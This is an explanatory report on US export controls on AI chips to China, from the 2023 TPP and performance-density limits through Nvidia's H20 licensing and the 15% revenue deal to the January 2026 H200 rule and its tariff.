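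BIS also replaced the old performance figure with TPP. Companies had complained that the 2022 rule did not define an "operation" and that the industry had no agreed meaning for the word. Exporters had therefore been unsure which chips needed a licence, even though the limit was numerical. BIS agreed and worked out the new definition with its technical advisers from industry.

The other new measure was performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its processor in square millimetres. The area counts only if the manufacturer used an advanced process, roughly 16 nanometres or below. BIS wanted to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Three chips with a TPP of 1,600 together have the same theoretical power as one with a TPP of 4,800. Under the new rule, a chip with a TPP of 1,600 fell into the most powerful class if its processor was smaller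 than about 270 square millimetres, which put its density above 5.92.

For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the limits were as follows:

| TPP | Performance density | Treatment of exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notification to BIS |
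| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notification to BIS |

The A800 and the H800 had a TPP above 4,800, so they now needed licences. The rule was to take effect on 17 November 2023, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the requirement for its most powerful data-centre chips applied immediately. Nvidia had been able to sell the A800 without a licence for about a year, and the H800 for less.

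The controls did not cover other chips if their TPP was below 4,800 and they were not designed or marketed for data centres. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, has a TPP of about 5,300. In December 2023 Nvidia released a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

### Notification and the headquarters test

For the less powerful data-centre chips, and for gaming chips with a TPP above 4,800, BIS created a procedure quicker than licensing. The exporter needed a written purchase order, except for samples, and had to notify BIS at least 25 calendar days before shipping. The notification had to give the chip's TPP and performance density and include a data sheet or similar document showing how the company designed and marketed it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*.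 BIS reviewed the notification with the other export control agencies. By the 25th day after registration, the exporter learned whether it could ship or had to apply for a licence.

In April 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) settled some details of the notification procedure. One notification could cover repeated shipments of the same product to the same user, up to a stated quantity and value. The time limit for review would be paused only if government funding ran out, a catastrophe struck or the computer system failed for several days. Questions to the applicant and checks on the buyer, which pause it in ordinary licensing, would not. Exporters using the procedure therefore had a much better idea of when they would get an answer, but were less sure what it would be, because the regulation does not list the grounds on which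 BIS may object. They could not use the procedure where the EAR's separate rules on end users required a licence, as they do for companies on the Entity List.

The April 2024 rule also introduced case-by-case review for these chips in two sections of the EAR, one on end uses and one on the activities of Americans. BIS explained that the chips "do not warrant a presumption of denial". Case-by-case review of AI chips for China therefore began before 2026, but for a weaker class of chip.

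The 2023 rule also applied to Chinese companies abroad. BIS had seen reports that they were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres outside China. It now required a licence to send controlled chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knew that the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese cloud company could no longer avoid the requirement by taking delivery in Germany, for example. But the requirement depended on who received the chips, so a Chinese company could still rent computing power from a foreign owner. BIS asked cloud providers for comments on that problem but left it for later.

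BIS also extended the licence requirement to most countries in groups D:1 and D:4, which it lists over national security and missile technology concerns, because it worried that buyers there would pass chips on to China. It presumed approval for exports to these countries unless the recipient was a company covered by the headquarters test.

### The H20

The new limits made it hard to design a data-centre chip that needed neither a licence nor a notification. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more needed a density below 1.6 to avoid both. That required a processor larger than 1,500 square millimetres, but standard equipment can print a single piece of silicon no larger than about 858 square millimetres. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 was easier to design, because it stayed outside the controls if its processor was larger than about 750 square millimetres.

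Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, falls just within these limits. It has the same processor as the H100, with an area of 814 square millimetres, but performs only 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its TPP is therefore 296 × 8 = 2,368, which is 32 below the limit, and its density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Links to other chips (GB per second) | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
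|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's computing power, so it is much worse for training. But BIS's limits no longer covered the links between chips, and Nvidia restored them to full speed. The limits had never covered the connection to memory, which is faster on the H20 than on the H100.

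Fast memory is most useful when a trained model answers questions, because the chip must read the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, to produce each word or part of a word. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes if each is an 8-bit number. The H20 can read all of them about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times, so the H20 can be faster for a single user. When a chip serves many users at once, it can use each reading for all of them, and the H100's greater calculating power matters more. BIS had designed its limits to control chips for training, which they did fairly well, but they did not suit a chip that was mainly useful for running trained models.

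Nvidia planned two smaller data-centre chips for China along with the H20, and they came equally close to the limits. The L20 has a density of 3.1, against a limit of 3.2. The L2 has a TPP of 1,544, against a limit of 1,600.

A company can plan a product this precisely only when the government publishes its limits and keeps to them, so that the plan doesn't depend on an official's opinion of the buyer. The drawback for the government was that engineers also used the limits as a design specification, reducing the capabilities the rule measured and keeping or improving the others.

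The limits still weakened the chips designed to meet them. The A800 had a third less link speed than the A100, while the H20 had 85% less calculating power than the H100, so the second rule was harder to design around than the first. But exporters could not rely on the published limits for long, because a successful design gave BIS a reason to change them. In December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit in a way that enabled China to do AI, she would control it the very next day. However, BIS did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025.

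### What remains in force in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security still uses total processing performance and performance density to determine which AI chips it controls, and its *15 CFR Part 740* still includes the notification procedure. The definition of controlled chips has not included the 2022 limit on link speed since the 2023 rule removed it.

The headquarters test still applied after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025. That rule, a Biden administration measure, had extended licence requirements for AI chips to most of the world, and some exporters wondered whether the test had ended with it. On 31 May 2026 BIS told them to keep applying for licences because the test predated the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes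 the guidance as resolving an ambiguity that the rollback had created. The earlier licence requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 returned on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

The January 2026 rule narrowed the presumption of denial. The A100 and the H100, the two chips named in the letter to Nvidia, fall within the rule's limits for case-by-case review. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption for Chinese companies' operations in other countries, so a Chinese company may face a stricter policy for a data centre in Germany than for one in Shanghai.

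## The licence requirement for Nvidia's H20, 2025

Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just below the published limits on AI chips, and until April 2025 it sold the chip in China without a licence. Over the next four months, without amending a published rule, the US government required a licence, promised to approve applications, asked for a share of the revenue and issued licences.

### The letter of April 2025

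On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, Hong Kong, Macau and the other countries in group D:5, or to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent there. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed of its links to other chips, or a combination of the two. On 14 April officials added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia (2025) disclosed both messages in a notice to investors.

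The letter restricted the H20 for its two strongest features. The published limits covered neither, so an engineer working from the EAR had no reason to limit either one. The word "combination" is also hard to apply because Nvidia's description of the letter gives no formula for weighing the two speeds against each other, whereas the EAR give one for calculating TPP.

Officials told Nvidia that they were addressing the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer in China. Under the 2022 rule, an exporter already needed a licence if it knew that a chip would go into one. The letter restricted every sale, including one to an online retailer, because such use was possible, regardless of what the exporter knew. Nvidia's account of the reason does not mention running trained AI models, which is what the H20 was best suited for.

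Nellis and Freifeld report in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the Commerce Department confirmed the requirement also applied to AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips. In 2022 BIS had followed its letters with a published rule six weeks later, but this time it began licensing the H20 without first publishing such a rule.

### The cost to Nvidia

Nvidia first estimated that the licence requirement would lead to $5.5 billion in charges, and its shares fell 6%. The final charge was $4.5 billion, which covered H20s already in stock and commitments to suppliers that Nvidia no longer expected to need. The company had designed the chip mainly for China, so it could not easily sell the stock elsewhere.

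In its results for the quarter to 27 April, Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion before the requirement took effect and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion more in the following quarter, bringing the total to about $10.5 billion in less than four months. Without the charge, Nvidia's adjusted gross margin for the April quarter would have been 71.3% instead of 61.0%. AMD expected to lose $1.5 billion in sales over the full year, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

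Nvidia later sold about $650 million of H20s to an unrestricted customer outside China, which let it reverse $180 million of the charge. Its total revenue in the quarter to 27 July was still 56% higher than a year earlier, at $46.7 billion. A smaller designer with a single product for China might not have survived a similar licence requirement.

Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025), the company's report to the securities regulator for that quarter, warns that a new chip may fall under new controls by the time it is ready for sale, and gives the H20 as the example. Nvidia had complied with the published limits, but the licence requirement for the H20 was based on other measurements.

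### The July assurance and the 15% arrangement

In mid-July 2025 Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 in China again and that the government had assured it of licences. Chief financial officer Colette Kress told investors on Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the government began reviewing the applications in late July. Officials had therefore promised licences about two weeks before the review started. Defense, State and Energy could still recommend denial, but they would have been opposing a decision the government had already announced to Nvidia.

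Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also raised the matter directly with President Trump. On 11 August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China, according to the Associated Press' *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025). Trump said that he had first asked for 20% and that Huang had bargained him down. OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (2025) quotes him as saying he wanted Nvidia to pay the country something "because I'm giving you a release".

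Bernstein Research forecast that Nvidia would sell more than $15 billion of H20s to China by the end of the year and that AMD would sell $800 million of its own chips there, according to PYMNTS. A 15% share of those sales would have given the government about $2.4 billion. Huang had also promised Trump that Nvidia would invest up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure in the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by PYMNTS.

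No public document set out the terms. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the licences did not include the payment as a condition. According to The National (2025), White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said that the Commerce Department was still working out the details and that other companies might face similar arrangements. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the deal a "beta test" and asked why the government should not expand it, according to Fortune (2025). Exporters of other controlled goods now had reason to expect to pay for a licence, but they could not look up the rate or which products it would cover.

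Trump also said he might allow sales of a chip from Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation, if the company reduced its performance by 30% to 50%. He did not give an exact figure or say which measure of performance he meant, both of which the published limits specify.

### Licences with few sales

In August the government licensed Nvidia to ship certain H20 products to certain customers in China. By 27 August Nvidia had shipped none. Kress said that it could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to 26 October if geopolitical problems eased, but Nvidia left these sales out of its forecast. It was right to do so, as its later reports show:

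| Period | H20 revenue |
|---|---|
| Quarter to 27 April 2025 | $4.6 billion, before the licence requirement |
| Quarter to 27 July 2025 | About $650 million, none of it from customers based in China |
| August to November 2025 | About $50 million under the licences |
| August 2025 to February 2026 | About $60 million in total under the licences |

KRDO reported that Nvidia could not ship H20s to China in the July quarter because officials had not published guidelines for the 15% payment. The dates do not support this, because the government granted the licences only after that quarter ended. The missing guidelines may have delayed later shipments. Nvidia warned investors that a government request for a percentage of its revenue could expose it to lawsuits, raise its costs and help competitors that paid nothing.

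Pressure from Beijing probably did more to hold back sales. Fortune (2025) reported that China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about whether H20s could be tracked or switched off remotely. Nvidia said that the Chinese government raised the issue publicly after American legislators proposed mandatory features in chips, and that the government's questions discouraged customers from buying. Nvidia denied that its chips had built-in vulnerabilities. The legislators' proposals had therefore reduced demand for a chip that the executive branch was licensing, even though they had not become law. Chinese regulators were also investigating whether Nvidia unfairly discriminated against Chinese customers by complying with US export controls.

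In its report for the quarter to 26 October, Nvidia (2025) called H20 sales insignificant. Its revenue from all products sold to companies with headquarters in China, including Hong Kong, was $3.0 billion, down from $8.1 billion a year earlier. The company also said officials had widened their demand and now expected 15% "or more" of its revenue from licensed products generally. Officials still had not published a regulation.

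The total of $60 million comes from Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report filed in February 2026. A 15% share of that would be $9 million, less than 0.5% of what the government might have collected based on the August forecasts.

### The bar on licence fees

Lawyers and former officials questioned the arrangement as soon as Trump confirmed it. The White House replied that the legality and the mechanics were "still being ironed out", according to Tom's Hardware's *White House confirms it's still figuring out the legality of the revenue-sharing*. It did not offer a legal theory, so most of the arguments on the government's side are ones that it could make but has not made. Its critics have anticipated some of them.

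Under ECRA, "no fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. In *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, Dong (2026) argues that a percentage of sales revenue is such a fee. Dong is a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, an advocacy group, and the article urges companies and states to sue.

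The government could answer that Congress was barring charges for handling applications, such as a filing fee. The 15% share is due later, when a company that already has a licence makes a sale. One former official told Export Compliance Daily that ECRA forbids any fee "in connection with a license", which would defeat this answer, but the statute's wording is narrower. Dong's case relies more on Trump's statement that he asked for money in return for letting Nvidia sell, which makes the payment part of the decision on the application.

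The licences do not mention the payment, which helps the government because it can call the 15% a separate agreement. The omission also makes the money harder to collect, because Nvidia could refuse to pay without breaking a licence condition. BIS could respond, however, by revoking Nvidia's licences without notice.

A challenger would also have to show that a court can hear the case. ECRA rules out the usual form of court review, but a court may still act when an agency plainly violates a clear and specific prohibition. Dong argues that the fee bar is such a prohibition, and that two earlier challenges to BIS's authority failed to identify one. The government may reply that judges should not interfere in national security. Dong responds that the case would concern only the payment, not BIS's technical judgement about the chip.

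If the 15% is not a fee, it may be a tax, which only Congress can impose. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States*, the Supreme Court distinguished charges that recover the cost of a government service from charges that raise general revenue. BIS might spend about as much on reviewing a $1 million sale as a $1 billion one, yet a 15% share would be $150,000 of the smaller sale and $150 million of the larger. The government could argue that a tax is compulsory, whereas Nvidia negotiated this payment, but that argument is weak if Nvidia could not lawfully make the sale without agreeing to pay.

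### The ban on export taxes

The Constitution's Export Clause also forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State", and even Congress cannot authorise a charge that violates it. To decide whether a charge is an export tax, courts look at whether it depends on the quantity or value of the goods and how closely it matches a government service. Dong takes this test from *Trafigura Trading LLC v. United States*, a federal appeals court case.

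A port may charge a ship for using its dock because the shipowner gets a service in return. Erik Jensen, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, told Fortune (2025) that he could not see how the government could describe the chip payments as a fee for a service. The payments rise with the value of the sale, and Nvidia gets only permission to sell in return.

The government has a better answer to this objection than to the fee bar. TSMC makes the H20 in Taiwan and the chips reach China without passing through the United States, so they may not count as goods exported "from any State". Dong concedes that some court decisions support this reading and that the Supreme Court has not settled the question. The government could make this argument and still keep its power to license the H20, because the EAR also cover these foreign-made chips. The objection is stronger against the later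 25% charge on the H200, which applies to chips that pass through the United States on their way to China.

### Who could sue

A plaintiff in a federal court must show a concrete injury that the challenged action caused and that a ruling could remedy. Nvidia and AMD could show this most easily, because they would pay the money. But they had agreed to the arrangement, and they needed further licences from the officials they would be suing. PYMNTS reported that experts cited by The Hill found it unclear who apart from Congress could sue.

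Dong argues that many others could, because the licences themselves would harm them. Huawei and the Chinese chip designer Cambricon would face a competitor that the government had previously kept out. Cloud companies outside China could lose Chinese customers who now rent computing power from them, and American AI companies would face Chinese rivals with more chips. Buyers in other countries, and chip designers that compete with Nvidia for TSMC's limited manufacturing capacity, might wait longer or pay more for their chips.

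The remedy might not help these plaintiffs. If a court struck down only the payment, the licences could remain in force and Nvidia could afford to charge less, which would leave Huawei worse off. Dong answers that Trump's statements suggest he would not have allowed the licences without the payment, so a ruling against the payment would also undo the licences. The government could reply, citing the text of the licences, that it never made them conditional on payment.

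Other potential plaintiffs suffer from the payment itself. Chinese buyers might have to pay higher prices, but Dong thinks they would rather do that than risk losing access to the chips. American states that tax Nvidia could claim lost revenue. Most of them calculate a company's tax as follows:

State tax = tax rate × company's net income × (sales in the state ÷ total sales)

The payment lowers Nvidia's net income unless the company can pass the whole cost on to its customers. California, where Nvidia has its headquarters, would then collect less tax. On actual H20 sales, however, the payment would reduce Nvidia's income by at most $9 million, and a state would lose only the tax on its share of that amount. The small volume of sales also makes it hard for a competitor to prove much harm from the H20 licences.

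### The arguments over selling the chip

Nvidia's main argument for selling the H20 is that it keeps Chinese developers on American technology. Developers write AI software for a particular company's chips, and Nvidia's large set of programming tools, called CUDA, works only with its own. Chinese developers who can't buy from Nvidia have a reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips. Huawei could then offer chips abroad with plenty of software ready to run on them. The effect could spread through open-source models such as China's DeepSeek and Qwen, which people around the world download. Nvidia told investors that its influence could weaken significantly if the most popular of these models ran on competitors' platforms.

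Huang similarly argued to Trump that a continued ban would help Huawei and push Beijing to develop its own technology faster. Trump publicly added a different argument, calling the H20 "obsolete" and saying that China already had an equivalent.

These arguments are hard to reconcile. If China had plenty of equivalent chips, its developers could already do without Nvidia, and a licence would do little to keep them using its chips. If China lacked such chips, the H20 would give it something it could not otherwise get. The arguments can both hold if Chinese companies could make chips as good as the H20 but not enough of them to meet demand.

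Opponents of the sales can point to the H20's fast memory, which makes it well suited to running trained models. This use was growing quickly. Huang said in May 2025 that AI systems were generating ten times as much text and other output as a year earlier. Trump called the chip obsolete, which describes its calculating power better than its usefulness for running models. A Chinese company could also use H20s to serve its customers and keep its more powerful chips for training new models.

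Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) considers the H20 and MI308 unlikely to transform China's prospects in AI. It objects that the government could use national security and export licences as leverage in deals with private companies. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi argued that by putting a price on its security concerns, the United States was telling China and its own allies that its principles were negotiable.

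The payment does not address the reason officials gave in April, because a chip is equally useful in a Chinese supercomputer whether Nvidia keeps 85% of the price or all of it. Officials may have come to think that the risk was small, or that the ban helped Huawei too much. In either case, they could have withdrawn the letter and gone back to the published limits. Instead, they kept the licence requirement, so Nvidia still needed their approval for later sales.

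## The January 2026 rule for the H200 and its equivalents

On 8 December 2025, about four months after the US government licensed the H20, President Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to "approved customers" in China and other countries. Under his terms, quoted by DW, "25% will be paid to the United States of America". The offer excluded Blackwell and its planned successor, Rubin, according to Fortune (2025). *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an alert from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, adds that Trump promised the same terms to AMD, Intel and other American companies with similar chips.

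BIS released a rule on 13 January 2026 to carry out the announcement, and the rule took effect two days later. On 14 January Trump signed a proclamation that put a 25% tariff on US imports of the H200 and AMD's MI325X.

### The performance limits

A chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Anyone can work out both figures from a data sheet. Manufacturers often advertise a chip's speed with "sparsity", a technique that skips some calculations involving zeros, but TPP uses the "dense" speed without it, which is half as high for the chips below. Multiplying the dense speed by the bit length gives the TPP, because data sheets already count each multiply-accumulate operation as two.

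Nvidia lists the H200 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second with sparsity. Its dense speed is half that, 1,979 trillion, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. AMD lists the MI325X's dense speed as 2,614.9 trillion, so its TPP is 20,919. For the B200, a Blackwell chip, Nvidia lists a board of eight at 72,000 trillion operations a second with sparsity, or 4,500 trillion dense operations a second per chip. Nvidia lists the memory bandwidth of an eight-chip system as 64,000 gigabytes a second, or 8,000 per chip.

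| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB per second) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The MI325X's total processing performance (TPP) is only 81 below the limit of 21,000, so BIS probably chose that limit to include it. The H200 calculates as fast as the older H100 but has 43% faster memory, and its TPP is 6.7 times that of the H20. The B200 exceeds the limits on both TPP and memory bandwidth, so it still faces a presumption of denial.

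### Enough chips for American buyers

A chip below the limits gets case-by-case review only if the applicant also makes a set of certifications. The applicant must tell BIS how many units of the chip it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States for use there. It must also report the chip's TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, speed of links to other chips, amount of memory in the package and peak power use, and explain any changes since launch. Of these specifications, BIS limits only TPP and memory bandwidth. It restricted link speed in 2022 but now only requires exporters to disclose it.

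The applicant must show that the exports will not delay any existing or new order from a US customer for use in the United States, allowing for normal lead times. This requirement covers orders for any of the applicant's chips made with advanced processes, so a late Blackwell order could count against an H200 sale. The applicant must also show that production for China will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for US users. A foundry is a factory that makes chips for other companies, as TSMC does for Nvidia.

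The foundry condition, taken literally, is very hard to meet. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that TSMC makes the H200 with the same manufacturing process and packaging lines as Blackwell. TSMC's chief executive had described its advanced capacity as "about three times short" of demand. SK Hynix, which has roughly 60% of the high-bandwidth memory market, had sold its entire output through 2026.

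A claim to meet the condition is also hard to disprove, because it depends on what a foundry would have made without the Chinese orders. Nvidia could argue that it would have used the capacity for customers in Europe or Japan, whom the condition does not protect. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the think tank IAPS, adds that foundries have no reason to report how they allocate capacity, though an American company with a delayed order has a reason to complain to BIS. BIS promised to check certifications routinely by "any methods it deems appropriate", but it would need a foundry's order books to check this one properly.

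The rule's effect depends on how strictly officials read the condition. McGuire writes in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* that a faithful reading would probably block most or all exports, while a loose one would not address the original security concerns. Chips already in stock are the easiest case, because selling them uses no new capacity.

### The 50% volume cap

The rule also caps exports of each chip to China and Macau at half the amount shipped for use in the United States between the chip's commercial launch and the date of the application.

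The Bureau of Industry and Security words the cap in two ways. Its introduction to the rule compares amounts of "product", which suggests counting chips, while the regulation compares total TPP. For identical chips, both give the same answer. If Nvidia has shipped 1,000,000 H200s to American customers, half of that by count is 500,000 chips. Half of their total TPP is 7.916 billion, which is also 500,000 chips, since each H200 has a TPP of 15,832.

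A cap based on the number of chips and a cap based on total TPP give different limits if a product comes in models with different TPPs. The H200 NVL, a lower-power model for air-cooled servers, has a TPP of about 13,370. If Nvidia had sold 1,000,000 of these in the United States and wanted to export the standard H200, the chip-based cap would allow 500,000, but the TPP-based cap would allow only about 422,000. The regulation identifies a product by its specifications, so officials would probably treat the two models as separate products with separate caps.

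It is also unclear whether an exporter with several licences faces a single cap or a separate one for each licence. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes the cap as covering chips exported "under the license", which could allow an exporter to reach 50% on each licence. The regulation refers to the total exported to China or Macau, which favours a single cap.

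The cap also rules out chips made only for China, because it limits exports to half of a chip's US sales. A B200 running at half speed, the largest cut that Trump had suggested for a Blackwell chip, would have a TPP of 18,000, which is within the processing limit. But Nvidia would also have to slow the chip's memory and sell the slower version in the US before it could qualify for export to China.

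In its summary of the rule, BIS added that a chip must have been commercially available in the United States when the rule was published, but the conditions in the regulation do not include this requirement. A chip launched in 2027 that met those conditions would therefore qualify under the regulation but not under the summary.

Estimates of the cap depend on past sales, which the companies do not publish by model. CNAS starts from about two million H200s sold worldwide and assumes that 85% went to American users, which gives a cap of 850,000 H200s. Adding the MI325X raises the total to the equivalent of about 890,000, and including every older chip that qualifies raises it to 2.3 million. McGuire assumes that Americans bought all two million H200s, which gives a cap of one million. IAPS expects the cap to rise by about 150,000 chips a quarter at first, then level off as American buyers move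 to newer chips.

### Military users, cloud customers and trained models

The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. Military users and anyone on the Entity List or under certain Treasury sanctions may not be party to the sale or have remote access to the chips.

These exclusions follow BIS's own definitions and lists. McGuire notes that the Defense Department identifies Tencent, a large Chinese internet and cloud company, as a "Chinese Military Company", but the rule does not refer to that department's list. Tencent could therefore still qualify, although Defense officials could recommend refusing the licence. Research by Georgetown's CSET, cited by CNAS, found that nearly three-quarters of the organisations with multiple AI contracts from China's military were civilian companies reporting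 no state ownership, so a buyer's ownership is a poor guide to whether it supplies the military.

Many likely buyers are cloud companies. The exporter must give BIS a description of how the buyer screens its customers. In its introduction to the rule, BIS calls for "rigorous" screening, but the regulation requires only the description, so officials have to decide what screening is good enough. The exporter must also list the intended remote users that are in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, Belarus, Cuba, North Korea or Venezuela, or that have a parent company there. A Chinese cloud company's list could be very long, and the rule sets no timetable for updating it.

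If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify what will happen to AI models trained on the chips. Without BIS's agreement, the buyer and its cloud customers may not pass a model's weights (the numbers set during training) to users not named in the licence application. They also may not give barred parties remote access to a trained model.

Read literally, the condition on weights would stop a company such as Alibaba from publishing a model trained on H200s for anyone to download, as it does with its Qwen models. The condition would not apply to a company that used its own chips and rented none out, though that company could release a similar model. Any company offering a public chatbot would find it difficult to comply with the condition on remote access, because a military user could open an account under another name.

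The exporter must also describe the physical security at the buyer's site. The rule sets no minimum standard for guards, locks or inventories.

BIS can check some of this information before it grants a licence, for example by comparing the buyer with its lists. It has much less control afterwards. CNAS cites Sophgo, a company that Huawei probably used as a front to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC. CNAS recommends technology that verifies a chip's location, which could show that someone had moved the chip but not who was using it remotely.

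IAPS doubts that BIS would detect the transfer of a model's weights inside China. It also argues that the threat of refusing later sales means little to a buyer that has received hundreds of thousands of chips at once. Officials could keep more influence by licensing smaller batches, since a buyer waiting for its next delivery has more to lose.

### Testing in an American laboratory

Before each shipment, an independent laboratory must confirm the chips' specifications. It may test a sample it chooses. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there and have the necessary expertise. No company from China or another embargoed country may control it, and it may not have a financial interest in any party to the sale or earn anything from the export beyond its fee.

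The laboratory checks that total processing performance (TPP), memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity do not exceed the figures in the application. This is the easiest certification to verify, because the laboratory can measure the chips before they leave the country. It would catch an exporter that tried to pass off a faster chip as an H200. But the test does not show officials who will use the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in a press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), that testing would verify "performance and security", but the rule does not specify a security test.

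BIS may disqualify a laboratory "at any time and for any reason", without finding that the laboratory or the exporter did anything wrong. It does so by sending a letter to an exporter or posting a notice on its website. Every exporter using that laboratory then loses access to case-by-case review until it names a qualified replacement.

### Qualification and approval

Meeting all these conditions entitles an exporter to a review but does not guarantee a licence. The rule does not weight the conditions or specify how officials should compare, for example, a buyer that has excellent site security and some military customers with a buyer that has neither. Officials may approve fewer chips than the volume cap allows, such as 10,000 for a company that asked for 100,000. The rule does not use Trump's phrase "approved customers", and it contains no list of such customers or way to join one.

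The rule also gives officials some discretion to favour exporters. An applicant can qualify for case-by-case review by promising to submit its certification before export, so officials may have to judge the application before they have all the evidence. An applicant that cannot meet a condition faces a presumption of denial, but officials may still grant the licence. The government can therefore choose not to apply the volume cap, and CNAS calls the rule a "statement of current policy, rather than a hard constraint".

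### Shipments from abroad and Chinese companies outside China

Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial if TSMC's finished chips go straight from Taiwan to Shanghai, or if a distributor reexports them from Singapore. It also presumes denial for transfers within China, including when a buyer applies for the new licence it needs to resell its H200s to another Chinese company.

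BIS did not explain why it excluded these routes. The exclusion supports the testing requirement, because an exporter must bring the chips to the United States, where a laboratory can examine them before they reach China. It also means the import tariff can apply to them.

The rule keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations in other countries. McGuire sees one advantage in this for the United States, which is that Chinese cloud companies cannot use these chips to compete with American ones around the world. The disadvantage is that all the licensed chips go to China itself, where they can support the most sensitive uses. Chinese companies can then send Chinese-made chips to their foreign data centres, because they need fewer of them at home.

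The regulation provides case-by-case review for users in China and applies the presumption only to "all other applications", although one sentence in BIS's introduction could suggest that the presumption covers every company headquartered in China, wherever the chips go. BIS also amended the EAR's separate section on end users so that its headquarters test would not bring back the presumption for sales to users in China.

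### How an import tariff charges exports

In the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), Trump relied on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. This law lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. He cited a Commerce Department finding that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. The 25% duty applies to chips within two narrow ranges, and to products that contain them:

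| TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB per second) | Chip that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Above 14,000 and below 17,500 | Above 4,500 and below 5,000 | H200 |
| Above 20,800 and below 21,100 | Above 5,800 and below 6,200 | MI325X |

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) names these two chips as examples. The duty does not apply to chips for large US data centres, repairs, research, startups, consumer or industrial products, or public bodies in the United States. It therefore falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes it as covering chips meant for any customer outside the United States. But Nvidia can avoid the duty on an H200 for a German customer by shipping it directly from Taiwan, whereas a chip for China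 has to enter the United States to qualify for case-by-case review.

White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains how the two measures work together. A company imports the chips, pays the duty, has them tested and exports them under its licence. The proclamation rules out drawback, the refund of duty that importers can often claim when they re-export goods. Testing the chips in a foreign trade zone, where companies can hold imports before paying duty, would probably not avoid the tariff, because BIS requires testing in US "customs territory" and customs law generally treats these zones as outside it.

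Customs officials charge the 25% tariff on the value of the import, whereas Trump announced 25% of sales. If Nvidia declared a chip at $20,000 and sold it in China for $30,000, the duty would be $5,000, or about 17% of the sale price. An exporter can wait for its licence before importing the chips, but if BIS revokes the licence after that, the exporter has already paid the duty.

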